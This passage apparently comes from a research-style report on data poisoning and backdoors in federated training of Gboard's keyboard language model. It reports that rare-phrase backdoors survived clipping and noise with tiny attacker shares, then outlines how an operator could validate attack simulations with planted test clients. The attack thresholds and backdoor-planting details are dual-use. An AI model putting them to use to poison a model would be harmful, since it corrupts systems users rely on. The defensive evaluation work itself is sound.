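When 16 devices shared a phrase, about nine of them were among the 20,000 devices in each round, or 0.046%. If the server selected phones at random, an attacker would need about 1,800 of the 4 million phones to match that share. This is less than half of the 0.1% of clients that Shejwalkar and colleagues consider a realistic limit for data poisoning. The model still learned all six phrases that had at least 14 copies on each device, despite clipping and noise.

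Those phrases were easy to backdoor because no honest user's text contradicted them. Still, the result is evidence from a real deployment that backdoors on rare phrases can survive Gboard's main protections, as the Reddit simulations had suggested.

### How an operator could check a simulation

Only the operator of a deployment can directly test whether a simulation predicts what happens in it. The operator could do this in five steps, and Google has already done versions of most of them for other purposes.

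| Step | Main cost | Main risk | What the operator could publish |
|---|---|---|---|
| Measure clients privately | phones' time and some privacy loss | false reports from compromised phones | noisy totals and histograms |
| Rebuild the simulation | engineering and computing | a match on the measured statistics only | code, settings and public data |
| Vary what is unknown | many simulated runs | a range too wide to be useful | every run and the prediction |
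| Insert test clients | about three weeks and 40 million updates per run, at the scale of the 2020 test | release of a poisoned model by mistake | the number of test clients, their data and their schedule |
| Compare | little | a misleading result from one run | predicted and measured attack impact |

**Measuring the clients.** Phones can report statistics that the server sees only as sums, such as how many examples they hold and how often they drop out. Scott and Cahill's method estimates the mix of classes this way. *A Survey on Federated Analytics* (2024) describes a scheme that measures directly how uneven clients' data are. For poisoning, the spread of honest updates is probably the most useful statistic, and it needs only two averages:

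spread = average of ‖Δₖ‖² − ‖average of Δₖ‖²

Here ‖Δₖ‖ is the length of client k's update. In the earlier toy cohort, the updates were +0.4, −0.2 and +0.1. The average of their squares is 0.07 and the square of their average is 0.01, so the spread is 0.06. The server already receives the sum of the updates, so each phone would only have to send one more number, the squared length of its update.

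The operator should add noise to these statistics, because a rare category could point to a few people. With a large cohort, the noise can be small enough to keep the statistics useful. In the simple scheme that Kuo and colleagues use for accuracy, the average size of the noise is the number of measurements divided by the product of ε and the number of clients. With 16 measurements and an ε of 1, the noise averages 16 percentage points for 100 clients but only 0.25 for 6,500.

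To rebuild the simulation for a keyboard, the operator could start with Stack Overflow or Reddit, choose users so that the amounts of data match those in the real deployment, and add the phone records that Yang and colleagues released. The operator should leave at least one statistic out of the fitting, such as the share of updates that reach the clipping limit, and check whether the simulation reproduces it.

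The operator may also be able to replace forum posts with text closer to private messages. Google Research's *Synthetic and federated* describes using large language models to generate text that mimics what users type. If private data influenced that text, the operator would need a privacy guarantee before publishing it.

Some properties of the deployment will remain unmeasured, such as how many honest users type the attacker's phrase. The operator can run the simulation with several plausible values for these properties and record the range of attack impact. Publishing that range before the live test would prevent anyone from adjusting the prediction afterwards.

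The operator can insert test clients into live training. It trains two models, one with attackers it controls and one without, and releases neither. This is feasible on a small population. McMahan and colleagues, for example, compared several privacy methods in production training, including on the Portuguese keyboard model. The test also needs few machines. If attackers make up 0.01% of clients, they supply an average of 0.65 updates per round in a cohort of 6,500, so a few synthetic devices could supply them all by taking part repeatedly. Reusing devices this way would not suit a test of a defence that tracks each client's history.

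Withholding the model reduces the risk but doesn't remove it. According to Zhang and colleagues, only engineers with specific permission can open Gboard's models during training, whereas many more people can obtain a released one. But every selected phone downloads the current model, so an attacker among the real clients could study it. The operator should also tell phone owners that their data and battery would be used to train a model they will never use.

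It is sensible to test with random phrases first because they should hardly affect the rest of the model. An untargeted attack could ruin a three-week run, so the operator might start that test from a saved copy of a trained model and stop once accuracy has dropped by a set amount. In Google's newer trusted-hardware system, the test would cover only data poisoning.

A single live run can still provide useful statistics if it contains enough separate planted phrases. If none of three phrases can be extracted from the model, the true extraction rate could still be as high as 63% (at 95% confidence). With none of ten, the limit falls to 26%. Ramaswamy and colleagues used only three phrases per combination to avoid overwhelming the training data. *Unmasking the Secret Code* gives another reason to limit the number, which is that planted phrases can affect one another.

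If the result falls outside the predicted range, the operator can use the measured statistics to look for the cause, such as honest updates that are more spread out than in the simulation. Once corrected, the simulation will fit the run that exposed the error, so only another live run can test it.
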